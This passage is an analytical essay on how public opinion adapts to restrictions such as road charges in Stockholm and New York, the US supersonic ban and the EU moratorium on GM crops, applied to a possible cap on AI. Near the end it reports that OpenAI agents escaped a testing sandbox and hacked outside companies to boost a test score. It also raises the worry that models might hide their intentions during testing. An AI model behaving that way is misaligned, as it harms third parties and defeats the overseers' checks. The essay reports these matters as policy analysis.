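
| Survey | Yes | No | Don't know | Yes, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, trial planned | 38% | 50% | 11% | 43% |
| 2005, shortly before the trial | 30% | 59% | 10% | 34% |
| April 2006, during the trial | 48% | 43% | 8% | 53% |
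| December 2007, charge permanent | 52% | 28% | 19% | 65% |
| 2010 | 50% | 25% | 20% | 67% |
| 2011 | 57% | 27% | 15% | 68% |

Most of the converts to the charge came during the first four months, although the last column makes it look as if people kept converting for years. Between April 2006 and December 2007 the yes share rose by only 4 points, while the no share fell by 15 and the undecided share more than doubled. Many opponents apparently stopped caring about the charge without coming to like it. The surveys covered slightly different areas, but this changes the results by only about 3 points.

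People also forgot that they had changed their minds. In 2006, 29 percent of respondents said they had become more positive about the charge that year. When the 2007 survey asked about the same year, only 13 percent said they had, although the yes share had risen by almost 20 points. Respondents' answers also implied that they had cut their car trips across the boundary by 5 to 10 percent, but private trips had fallen by about 30 percent. A pollster who wants to know whether people have got used to a restriction has to ask them before it starts, because they can't reliably say afterwards what they used to think.

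### Why opinion changed

The most popular explanation is that the charge worked better than people expected. In *The Stockholm congestion charging trial 2006*, Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues (2009) argued that travel times improved enough for the public to notice, and that this was pivotal. The later surveys weaken that argument. Belief that the charge reduced congestion rose only a little in 2006, and by 2010 it had fallen back to about its 2004 level, while support stayed high. Even among people who said the charge had no effect, support more than tripled from its lowest point.

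Changes in travel habits can't explain much of the shift either. Drivers who had found a better way to travel would mind the charge less, but support changed in the same way among people who never paid it. Among those who paid often, it rose from 15 to 53 percent.

Loss aversion can explain how the same driver could oppose the charge and later defend it. Suppose she pays €4 for a return trip at rush hour and saves time she values at €3. Without loss aversion, she would always oppose the charge. With a λ of 1.955, the €4 feels like a loss of €7.82 before the charge starts, so she opposes it even more strongly. Once she is used to paying, abolishing the charge would save her €4, but the slower journey would feel like a loss of €5.87, so she votes to keep it. This is the entrenchment that Alesina and Passarelli's model predicts. *The Swedish Congestion Charges*, a review ten years on, adds that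 charging for something that was free creates a risk of paying more than the trip is worth, which a loss-averse driver will especially dislike.

But the opinions of people without a car, who had no toll to pay, changed in the same way. Support fell most before the trial among those who didn't expect to pay. Status quo bias fits this better, since people can prefer the present arrangement with no money at stake. Hess and Börjesson (2019), in *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing*, examined surveys from four cities and also concluded that people seemed to accept charges because they were already in place, while their underlying attitudes changed little. *Determinants of congestion pricing acceptability* (2014) found much higher support in Stockholm than in Helsinki or Lyon, which had no charge, even after adjusting for other differences. Stockholm had resembled the other two cities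 before its trial.

Status quo bias does not easily explain the referendum result. Residents voted seven weeks after the charge had ended, when free roads were again the status quo, yet a majority supported the charge. Perhaps seven weeks was too short for their reference point to shift back, or perhaps the emptier roads had persuaded more of them than the surveys suggest. The evidence for status quo bias is stronger after 2007, when support stayed high even as people's belief in the benefits faded.

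Politics also helped. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* puts the most weight on how people classified the charge. At first they argued about it as a moral question about a broken promise, the environment and the freedom to drive. The referendum then gave it democratic legitimacy, and centre-right parties that had opposed it agreed to spend the revenue on a new bypass. Once all the parties accepted the charge, residents had little left to argue about. Newspaper coverage had also become more favourable, with the share of positive articles about the charge rising from 3 percent before the trial to 42 percent afterwards.

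Support can fall again when a government changes the charges. *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that support in Sweden declined slightly after officials revised them. If people had come to accept the old charge mainly because they were used to it, a revised one would lose some of that advantage.

### New York's late start

New York planned to charge most cars $15 a day to enter the busiest part of Manhattan, starting on 30 June 2024. Governor Kathy Hochul halted the plan less than four weeks before that date. *Congestion pricing* (Brachfeld, 2024) reported that voters were nearly twice as likely to support the pause as to oppose it. After the November election, Hochul revived the toll at $9, and it began on 5 January 2025.

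Siena College asked voters about New York's congestion pricing before and after it began. The statewide figures come from Siena College's *Hochul with a big lead in a very early Democratic primary look* (2025), NY1's *Congestion pricing disapproval falls* (2025) and a later Siena College release (2025). The city figures come from The Hill's *New York support for congestion pricing rises as Trump moves against policy*.

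| Poll | Voters | For the toll | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | State | 29% | 51% |
| December 2024 | City | 32% | 56% |
| March 2025 | State | 33% | 40% |
| March 2025 | City | 42% | 35% |
| May 2025 | State | 39% | 41% |
| June 2025 | State | 37% | 44% |

City voters moved from opposing the toll to favouring it within about three months, but the state as a whole never did. The change in the city is less certain because Siena changed its question. In December, it asked about Hochul's decision to bring the toll back. In 2025, it presented both her claim that the toll was working and President Donald Trump's opposing claim that it was an unfair tax on commuters, so some answers may reflect opposition to Trump, as Streetsblog NYC's *Wednesday's Headlines* (2025) notes. In March 2025, Quinnipiac University simply asked voters whether they supported the toll, and found 41 percent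 in favour and 54 percent against, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Thursday's Headlines* (2025).

A month after the toll began, the Partnership for New York City (2025), a business group that backs it, published a survey in which the answers depended heavily on the question. Six in ten voters said Trump should let the toll continue (CBS News, *6 in 10 say they want NYC congestion pricing to continue*), but only 37 percent of city voters said they supported it. Some people evidently disliked the toll but didn't want the president to abolish it.

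Trump's administration tried to stop New York's congestion toll in February 2025 by withdrawing federal approval. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the city's subways and buses, sued. A federal judge ruled in the MTA's favour in March 2026, and the administration appealed in June. The government's lawyers argue that the case belongs in a different court and that an agency can revoke an approval when its priorities change (Colon, 2026, *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King*). The appeal was still pending in November 2026. In July 2026, an appeals court rejected a separate attempt by two suburban counties to stop the toll (Uebelacker, 2026, *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll*).

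Meanwhile drivers kept paying, and Hochul became the toll's most visible defender. Trotter (2026), in *How Kathy Hochul Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Congestion Pricing*, attributes both her pause and her later enthusiasm largely to Trump, who made the toll a national controversy and then tried to end it. By then she also had something to lose, since the toll had raised $500 million in 2025. In October 2026 her office was publicising what the toll pays for, including an elevator at a subway station (pictured in Meyer (2026), *Friday's Headlines*).

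### What made the charges acceptable

Drivers in both cities could see a benefit within weeks. *A Congestion Pricing Victory Lap* (Kessler, 2026), an article from a group that supports the toll, reports that traffic in New York's zone has sped up by 11 percent. Most residents also lost little. In Stockholm, 60 to 65 percent of motorised trips to and from the centre were already made by public transport, so a minority of travellers paid most of the charge.

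Stockholm's voters also knew that the trial would end and that they would then decide whether to keep the charge, an advantage New York's toll lacked. Opponents had predicted crowded trains and jammed ring roads, and residents could check these predictions before voting. *Stockholm votes 'yes' to congestion charging*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, contrasts this with Edinburgh, where voters rejected a charge in a referendum held before anyone had paid. Two cities are too few to prove that the trial made the difference, and the evidence from cities with charges is probably too favourable, since politicians are more likely to start a charge where they expect it to work. In Norway, opposition to new tolls in Oslo, Bergen and Trondheim fell after the tolls began, but only Bergen reached a majority in favour.

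The revenue from the charges gave politicians a reason to keep them. Börjesson and Kristoffersson (2014) studied Gothenburg, which introduced its own charge in 2013, and concluded that whether a city starts charging depends more on party support and control of the revenue than on public opinion.

### Would people get used to an AI slowdown?

A cap on AI easily passes one of these tests, because most people would lose less from it than a regular driver loses to a road charge. A New Yorker who drives into Manhattan 20 days a month pays $180 a month in charges. Losing chatbots entirely would cost the median user about $11 a month, and a cap would cost less.

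Stockholm drivers learned more about whether the road charge worked on its first morning than voters might learn from ten years of an AI cap. A cap's main purpose is to prevent a disaster, and nobody can see a disaster that doesn't happen. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2 percent a year without a cap, and a voter thinks it equally likely that a cap halves this risk or does nothing. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 99 percent if the cap works and 98 percent if it doesn't. After one such year, her confidence that the cap works should rise only from 50 to 50.3 percent, and after ten it should be about 52.5 percent.

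This may matter less than it seems, because support in Stockholm rose even among people who saw no benefit. If status quo bias was the main cause, a cap could also become more popular just by staying in force. But drivers paid about the same charge each year, and inflation slowly reduced its real cost. Under a cap, people would give up more over time as the gap widened between today's models and those that companies could have built. They would be more likely to notice that gap if another country kept releasing better models.

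A trial could still lower resistance to a slowdown by showing people what they would lose. If a government barred the release of more capable models for six months, voters would find out whether their work suffered or businesses moved abroad, much as Stockholm's residents found out about the trains. But they would learn almost nothing about whether the pause made them safer. Unless the pause also covered training, companies could keep training new models and release them together when it ended. And unlike a road charge, a cap raises no money, so no transit authority or governor would lose $500 million a year if it lapsed.

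A slowdown starts with one advantage over road charges, because most Americans already say they want it. But in Stockholm and New York, support for the charges fell between the first proposals and the start. In Stockholm it fell by 9 points from 2004 to 2005. In New York, about half of the state's voters backed congestion pricing in early 2019, compared with 29 percent in December 2024, although the questions differed. Falls of that size would reduce the share of Americans who prefer a cap to no regulation from 63 percent to between 54 and about 40 percent. A popular slowdown may therefore be most at risk after politicians announce the details and before it takes effect, which is when Hochul backed down. Shortening that period would give opponents less time and let people start getting used to the slowdown sooner.

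## Supersonic airliners and genetically modified crops: technologies stopped before wide use

The United States stopped supersonic airliners, and the European Union stopped most genetically modified (GM) crops, before the public had used either. That makes these cases closer to a cap on AI than the road charges in Stockholm and New York, which affected drivers who were used to free roads. The airliner and crop restrictions lasted for decades, partly because few people missed technologies they had never used. But most people stood to gain little from either technology, whereas AI is already widely used.

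### Congress stops paying for a supersonic airliner

In 1963 President Kennedy committed the government to developing a supersonic airliner. By 1971 the government had spent nearly a billion dollars on the project, according to *The Supersonic Transport* (2019). Airlines ordered 122 of the planes, but according to HistoryLink, Boeing's first design proved too heavy and complex. Critics feared that the plane would be very noisy and might damage the ozone layer or alter the climate.

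The people building the American supersonic airliner had the most to lose. Boeing and General Electric stood to lose contracts, and thousands of workers stood to lose their jobs. National prestige was also at stake, since Britain and France were developing Concorde and the Soviet Union had the Tu-144.

On 18 March 1971 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 204 against further funding for the American supersonic airliner, as NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back* reported. Six days later the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring $134 million for two prototypes, according to the environmental group LCV's *1971 Scorecard Vote*. If three senators had switched sides, the Senate would have restored the money. President Nixon lobbied two wavering Republicans, and his vice president was ready to break a tie. Time's *How the SST Died* reports that 17 Republican senators, more than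 a third of the party's total, voted against the funding.

If people are loss-averse, those with jobs and contracts at stake should fight harder for the airliner than those who might one day buy a ticket. This seems to have happened. *Senate Defeats SST* describes pressure from the administration, labour and industry, but none from travellers. The supporters nearly won, and their defeat led to 7,500 layoffs.

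In May the Senate voted 58 to 37 to remove $85.3 million for the plane's continued development from another bill, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 54*. The margin against the plane had grown from 5 votes to 21 in eight weeks. Status quo bias may have contributed, because by then the status quo was to have no programme. But restarting a cancelled project usually costs more than continuing it, so senators also had a financial reason to refuse.

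In 1971 Congress stopped paying for the supersonic airliner but did not forbid anyone to build it. The head of the programme saw no sign that private investors would take over, according to The Press' *S.S.T. Project Likely to Die After Senate Vote* (1971). AI companies raise their own money, so a legislature that wanted a cap would have to prohibit something that companies were willing to fund. That is harder than cancelling a subsidy, and Congress ended even the airliner's subsidy only by a close vote.

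### A ban that lasted half a century

A closer parallel to a cap came in 1973, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) barred civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that the agency wanted to protect people from sonic booms, the thunder-like noise these aircraft make. Researchers at the time could not identify an acceptable level of boom. The agency thought planes might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, but it set no date for reviewing the ban.

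In 1990 the FAA proposed take-off and landing noise limits for supersonic aircraft, then withdrew the proposal in 1994, saying it needed more research. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land. A year later, the FAA proposed replacing the ban with a limit on the pressure of any boom that reaches the ground. Congress was considering a bill on the same subject in August 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026).

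People's reference points favoured the ban. Passengers had never crossed the country at supersonic speed, so slower flights did not feel like a loss. People on the ground were used to skies without sonic booms and would have minded losing that quiet. Even in 2026, the only savings the FAA could quantify were about $2.4 million in permit-handling costs, because nobody knows how much people would have valued flights that never existed.

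Status quo bias can't explain all 53 years of the ban, though. For much of that time, engineers had no quiet supersonic airliner to offer, so the original reason for the ban still applied. Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic until 2003, and no airline replaced it with another supersonic plane, even though the ban did not apply over the ocean. High costs would probably have kept most travellers on ordinary jets even without a ban.

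### Europe stops approving GM crops

In 1998 the European Union approved MON 810, a maize that the American company Monsanto had genetically modified to resist an insect pest. But in the late 1990s six member countries banned imports of GM maize or rapeseed that the EU had approved, according to *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2006), a fact sheet from the Office of the US Trade Representative. The EU then stopped approving new GM products.

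The EU stopped approving genetically modified crops without passing a law, and later denied that a moratorium existed. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had applied a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, the month the panel was set up (USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*). The panel also found undue delays for 24 of the 27 products in the complaint.

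Under the EU's rules, nobody could sell a new GM product until officials approved it, so a pause lasted as long as they put off a decision, and no politician had to vote to extend it. A rule that required government approval for each new AI model could become a cap in the same way, even if it was meant only as a safety check.

The cost of the pause fell mainly on foreigners. US industry groups claimed to have lost about $300 million a year in exports since 1998, according to *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's de-facto GM moratorium*, from the EU's research information service, CORDIS. By the time of the WTO ruling, the EU had decided on ten GM applications and was reviewing more than thirty others. Farming in Europe still changed very little. Down To Earth's *New directive provides necessary legal framework to complex issue* reports that in 2013 the GM maize MON 810 covered less than 1.5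 percent of the EU's maize area. Worldwide, farmers grew GM crops on 175 million hectares that year.

### Countries that grew the maize kept it

In 2015 the EU let member countries ban the growing of GM crops that the EU had already approved, including for reasons unrelated to safety, such as farm policy or land use (World Grain, *19 E.U. nations opt out of GM crop cultivation*). Nineteen of the 28 members asked to keep MON 810 out of all or part of their territory. Monsanto did not object to any of these requests (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/321*, 2016).

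None of the five countries where farmers grew the maize opted out, according to AgroPages' *19 European countries restricted the cultivation of GE crops*.

| | Asked for a ban | Did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers grew MON 810 | 0 | 5 |
| Farmers did not grow it | 19 | 4 |

If growing the crop had no effect on a country's choice, a split this complete would occur by chance about once in 780 times. The split fits the distinction between losing something already in use and forgoing a gain, because a ban would have taken the maize away from Spanish farmers, while French farmers would have kept planting the same crops as before.

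The five countries differed from the rest in other ways. AgroPages notes that the maize did not suit growing conditions everywhere, so farmers elsewhere had less use for it. The European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010), a survey of 30,800 people in 32 countries, found that 35 to 41 percent of people with an opinion supported GM food in Spain, Portugal, Slovakia and the Czech Republic, compared with 27 percent across the EU. But in Romania, the fifth country, only 16 percent did. Support was also low in the older EU members that had bans. People may come to accept whatever their country already does, but governments may also follow public opinion.

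### Shoppers who saw no benefit

Safety was the main reason Europeans gave for opposing GM food in the 2010 survey, followed by a lack of benefits. MON 810 helps a farmer fight insects, but someone buying food made from it would notice no difference. People who see no benefit in a product don't feel they are losing anything when a government keeps it off the market.

The survey also asked about apples that scientists had modified to resist disease, so that growers could use less pesticide. Support was 33 percent when the added gene came from another species, such as a bacterium, and 55 percent when it came from a wild apple. Both apples offered the same benefit, so the 22-point gap seems to reflect how much people cared about whether the method was natural, though slight differences in the questions may have contributed. Gaskell's *Agricultural Biotech And Public Attitudes In The EU* shows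 that Europeans were also very positive about biotechnology in medicine. The same hope for new medicines could weaken support for a cap on AI.

Worry about GM food seems to have faded before the restrictions did. In a 2019 EU survey, 27 percent of people picked GM ingredients from a list of 15 food concerns, making it the eighth most common choice (*2019 Eurobarometer Reveals Most Europeans Hardly Care About GMOs*, published in 2019 by ISAAA, a group that promotes crop biotechnology). In 2025, only 9 percent picked genome editing, a newer way to alter genes (Ingredients Network's *EU citizens have high food safety awareness*). People who don't worry about a technology may still have no reason to campaign for it. The pressure for change came mainly from plant breeders and others who expected to use it.

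### Loosening the rules by exemption

In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that crops made with newer gene-editing methods fell under the 2001 GM legislation, which predated those methods. Approval under that legislation could take more than ten years and cost up to €10 million, according to Food Online's *The European Parliament Approves The New Legislation On New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* (2026).

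Negotiators agreed on looser EU rules for gene-edited plants in December 2025, and the European Parliament adopted them on 17 June 2026. They will apply from July 2028, according to the European Commission (2026). Plants with a limited number of changes that could also have come from conventional breeding will follow a simpler path to market. Other gene-edited plants will stay under the GM rules, with some adjustments. Farm animals and microorganisms still have no equivalent path (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*).

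American and European officials both loosened their rules without arguing that the original fear had been foolish. The FAA would let planes fly supersonically if their booms were weak enough at ground level, and the EU exempted plants it considered equivalent to conventional ones. People used to the old protection could therefore feel that they were keeping it. A government might relax an AI cap in the same way, by exempting models that passed a particular test. People would have to trust that test, and a model's intentions are much harder to measure than a boom.

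### Would an AI pause continue by default?

Some critics of an AI pause argue that even a temporary one could last for decades. Suppose a government stops the training of more capable models until developers prove that such models are safe. If an AI might hide its intentions during testing, no developer could offer that proof, and the pause would continue. Chips and training methods would keep improving, so lifting the pause could cause a sudden jump in what AI can do. That jump would grow the longer the pause lasted, giving officials more reason to extend it. People who feared for their jobs, or had come to like things as they were, would also want the pause to stay.

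A temporary pause on a technology sometimes becomes permanent. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, the German government suspended operations at its oldest reactors for three months, and that suspension became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country. Many countries' bans on human cloning have also lasted. But scientists quickly lifted their 1974 moratorium on certain genetic experiments.

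The main reply is that commercial and military pressure would end an AI pause. A country that broke an international agreement could grow much richer than those that kept to it, as tax havens profit from ignoring other countries' efforts to raise taxes. Enforcement would also get harder as computing became cheaper. If the price of computing halves every two to three years, a restriction that makes computing ten times more expensive loses its effect in about seven to ten years.

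The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States soon followed. The treaty they signed in 1963 has lasted, but it let them continue testing underground. The American supersonic ban likewise covered only civil aircraft. An AI cap that exempted armed forces would also be easier to keep in place because governments would give up less, but it would leave some of the most dangerous uses unrestricted.

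Commercial pressure did little to advance either supersonic airliners or GM crops. The United States did not revive its supersonic project when Concorde reached the market, and most European countries did not plant GM maize even after losing a trade case. But much less money was at stake than with AI. On the highest estimate from the surveys of chatbot users, freezing models in July 2025 would have been costing Americans about $37 billion a year by March 2026, more than a hundred times the exports that American industry groups said they had lost in Europe.

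The critics are probably right that status quo bias could protect a pause from domestic voters, but it offers much less protection against a rival country or companies that have already spent heavily on the next model. A pause with an end date would at least force politicians to vote again to keep it, which neither the American ban nor the European moratorium did.

### When users count on the next model

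Supersonic travel and GM crops had identifiable opponents, such as people under a flight path or organic farmers next to a GM field, and few people felt they needed either technology. Frontier AI also has local opponents, near proposed data centres. But many people already use AI, and each new model reaches them as an update to a product they know. If they have come to expect updates, a cap could feel like a loss even though they would keep everything they already have.

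Suppose G is the value to a user of the improvements that a cap would prevent, and w is the share of those improvements she was counting on. That share counts as a loss, and the rest as a forgone gain:

felt cost of a cap = G · [1 + w(λ − 1)]

If the improvements are worth $10 a month and λ is 1.955, the cap feels like a cost of $14.78 to a user who was counting on half of the improvements. A voter who values the added safety at $15 would accept the cap if she was counting on less than about 52 percent of them.

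Her expectations should also fall once new models stop arriving. Suppose that better models had been adding $10 a month in value every year, and that users expect next year's improvement to be halfway between what they expected this year and what they got:

| Year of the cap | Improvement expected that year | Felt loss, with λ of 1.955 | Total improvement forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $19.55 | $10 |
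| 2 | $5 | $9.78 | $20 |
| 3 | $2.50 | $4.89 | $30 |
| 4 | $1.25 | $2.44 | $40 |

The benefits lost to the cap grow each year, but users mind the cap less. Something like this seems to have happened with air travel. Airliners had gone from propellers to jets by 1960, and airlines were ordering supersonic planes a few years later. Speeds then stopped rising, and today's passengers seldom complain that a flight across the country takes about as long as it did in the 1960s. Flying did get much cheaper, which may have made up for the lack of faster flights. AI companies under a cap could also make today's models cheaper and easier to use, so users would still see some progress.

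Nobody seems to have measured how much chatbot users count on better models. Most Americans say AI is moving too fast, so they are unlikely to feel entitled to the next release. Before GPT-5, few ChatGPT users chose the more powerful models available to them, which also suggests that w is low for the typical user. It is higher for investors, and probably also for programmers and others who plan their work around the next model's abilities.

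A cap would also disappoint fewer people if a government imposed it shortly after a major release, rather than a week before the release of a model that companies had been advertising for months. Foreign models could keep expectations high for longer. Europeans had no reason to envy Americans who ate GM maize, since it tasted the same, but a programmer under a cap could see what colleagues abroad could do with a better model.

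## How AI companies and governments weigh the losses from a slowdown

Most chatbot users probably don't count on the next model, so a cap would take away little they expected to have. But many executives, investors and officials have raised money, signed contracts or made policy on the assumption that better models are coming, or that their country will stay ahead of its rivals. They could feel a cap as a loss while most of the public accepted it. They also have ordinary reasons to resist, because a company or country that stops alone may fall behind. The leading AI companies' actions in 2026 mostly fit these ordinary reasons.

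### Plans as a reference point

Kőszegi and Rabin argue in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2006) that people judge an outcome against what they recently expected, which may differ from what they have. For example, someone who misses a concert she had planned to attend feels worse than someone who never expected to go.

People are seldom certain about what to expect, so in this theory the reference point can be a set of probabilities. The earlier formula for the felt loss from a cap, G · [1 + w(λ − 1)], also works if w is the probability a person gave that the next model would arrive. With a λ of 1.955, an investor who was 90 percent sure of the next model feels its loss as 1.86 times its value, while someone who gave it a 10 percent chance feels the loss as 1.10 times its value.

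The theory also explains why the same change can upset some people and not others. Merchants don't feel a loss when they sell their stock, because they planned to sell it, but they do when a sale falls through. Likewise, OpenAI's managers had planned to retire GPT-4o, but many of its users had expected to keep it. So investors who knew about a cap before investing would mind it less. A government could therefore reduce the sense of loss by announcing a cap early, although TikTok's owners and investors used similar advance notice to resist.

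A developer's spending plans can show what it expects, but not whether its managers are loss-averse. If a company has signed long contracts for computing power, a cap would let it keep selling its existing models but might leave it with bills it had expected to pay with revenue from better ones. Shareholders would then lose money however loss-averse they were.

### Are politicians less biased than voters?

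Politicians have advisers and practice in weighing policies, so they might be less prone to these biases than the public. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Nonrepresentative Representatives* by giving the same decision tasks to several hundred members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to several thousand citizens. These figures come from *Supporting Materials for "Non-Representative Representatives"*.

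| Choice | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| The economic plan described as the status quo | 67% | 64% |
| More money for a loan programme that had fallen short | 84% | 71% |
| A gamble, when the question was about saving lives | 41% | 36% |
| The same gamble, when the question was about deaths | 80% | 71% |

In the first task, one plan had economic growth of 3 percent and a budget deficit of 3 percent, and the other had 5 percent of each. The researchers varied which plan they described as current policy. Unbiased people would have picked the current plan about half the time on average. The paper concludes that politicians stick to the status quo more than citizens do, but the gap of 3 points could be due to chance, so it is safer to say that both groups are about equally biased.

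The loan task is harder to interpret. A government had put $500 million into a programme and recovered only $300 million or $450 million. Officials asked for another $100 million and expected to recover both that and the whole shortfall. Sheffer and colleagues treat a vote for the extension as the sunk-cost fallacy, which is spending more on something because one has already spent a lot on it. But if the officials were right, the extension was a good deal, so the politicians may just have trusted official forecasts more than citizens did.

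Politicians were no more patient than citizens either. Both groups chose between a $10 million community centre in six months and one with a larger budget in two years. On average, politicians would wait for a budget of at least $14.3 million, and citizens for at least $14.6 million. The politicians' answer implies that they discount the future by about 27 percent a year. At that rate, preventing a disaster ten years from now would count for 9 percent as much as preventing one today. Most of a cap's losses come early and most of its benefits late, so impatience alone could turn politicians against it. Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (2018), an article by two of the researchers, adds that politicians became less patient when told there would be an election during the wait, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

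The wording of the question had by far the largest effect. Twice as many politicians took the same gamble when the question described deaths as when it described lives saved. *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives* (Sheffer and Loewen, 2018) also found that gain and loss wording changed the choices of 440 local politicians in the United States.

### Professionals care less about safety

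Officials and executives may also want different things than the public does. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, each respondent judged nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals' features varied at random so that the researchers could isolate the effect of each one. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation. Either governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally.

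People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56 percent of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44 percent, a difference of 12 percentage points. Who wrote the rules and where they applied made only about a quarter as much difference. The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. In China it was small enough that it could be due to chance.

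Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 elite respondents, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 who had none of these. A safety aim had an effect 8.5 points weaker among the elite respondents. But they preferred government rules to company rules more strongly than the others did, so they were not simply against regulation.

Professionals and managers may be counting on growth from AI, as expectation-based loss aversion would suggest, or they may just stand to earn more from it. Some of the gap could also reflect differences between countries. In the Indian sample, which had one of the weakest preferences for safety, 58 percent of respondents were highly educated and 48 percent had high incomes, compared with 25 and 13 percent in the German sample. The researchers had not planned the elite comparison in advance, and few of these people hold any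 power over AI. The result is therefore only indirect evidence that decision-makers would be somewhat less enthusiastic about a cap.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for handling dangerous capabilities. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It replaced that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

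Anthropic's main argument was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused and the others did not, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) added that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive asking why a company should bind itself "if competitors are blazing ahead".

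The promise had also become harder to keep. In 2023 the models that might trigger a pause were far off, but by 2026 Anthropic was so close to some thresholds that it was unsure whether it had passed them. Members of Congress similarly found it easier to ban TikTok with a deadline months away than to enforce the ban once the deadline arrived. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such promises worthless.

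The new policy still contains two conditional promises to delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a highly capable model, it will hold back its own until it has a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can show strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. Managers who were especially averse to losing a lead would be unlikely to make the first promise, because it commits them to using up that lead to work on safety. Anthropic's managers seem most concerned to avoid falling behind. However, "clear evidence" and "significant lead" leave Anthropic a good deal of room to decide that neither promise applies.

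### OpenAI pauses some of its training

OpenAI slowed down alone in 2026, after an accident. On 21 July it revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies to get a better score on a security test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says that its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while staff ran smaller tests.

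This slowdown is evidence that a company may be willing to stop first, but OpenAI lost less by it than it would under a cap. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI was holding back the largest run only until it had more evidence that its models would behave as intended. Neither step took an existing model away from customers. OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, which OpenAI says it won't pass on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down.

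The accident probably made a difference because it turned a predicted danger into an actual loss. Another break-in could also have brought lawsuits or tighter regulation, so OpenAI's managers may have slowed down as much to protect the company as to protect the public.

One of the new rules uses status quo bias to promote safety by making a pause the default when staff are unsure. The monitoring system alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and they must pause the training run or test unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

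### Asking for limits on everyone

Several companies asked for help with a slowdown they would not carry out alone. In June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. By mid-July, the chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published proposals for regulating frontier AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing development (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

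Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Willison (2026) quotes him calling it "absurd" to race ahead regardless of the consequences. Yet OpenAI reported at the same time that AI was speeding up its own research (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026).

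A company can sincerely want a slowdown that includes all its rivals and still speed up if they don't slow down. Similarly, many students who use TikTok would pay for everyone to quit but would want to be paid to quit alone. But a company that expects no government to arrange a shared slowdown can also ask for one just for the publicity, so asking is weaker evidence that it wants a slowdown than pausing its own work would be.

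OpenAI has also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. It argues that risky capabilities will spread beyond a few leading companies as models from around the world approach today's frontier.

Investors could lose less under shared standards than under a fixed cap. If development could resume once safeguards improved, investors counting on the next model could still reasonably expect it, but later. Agreeing on when to stop is the hard part, because any rule will hurt some companies more than others.

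### Losing the lead to China

President Trump has objected that slowing AI would help China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the same argument from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that stopping unilaterally would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute noted that the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan, backed by more than $53 billion, for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

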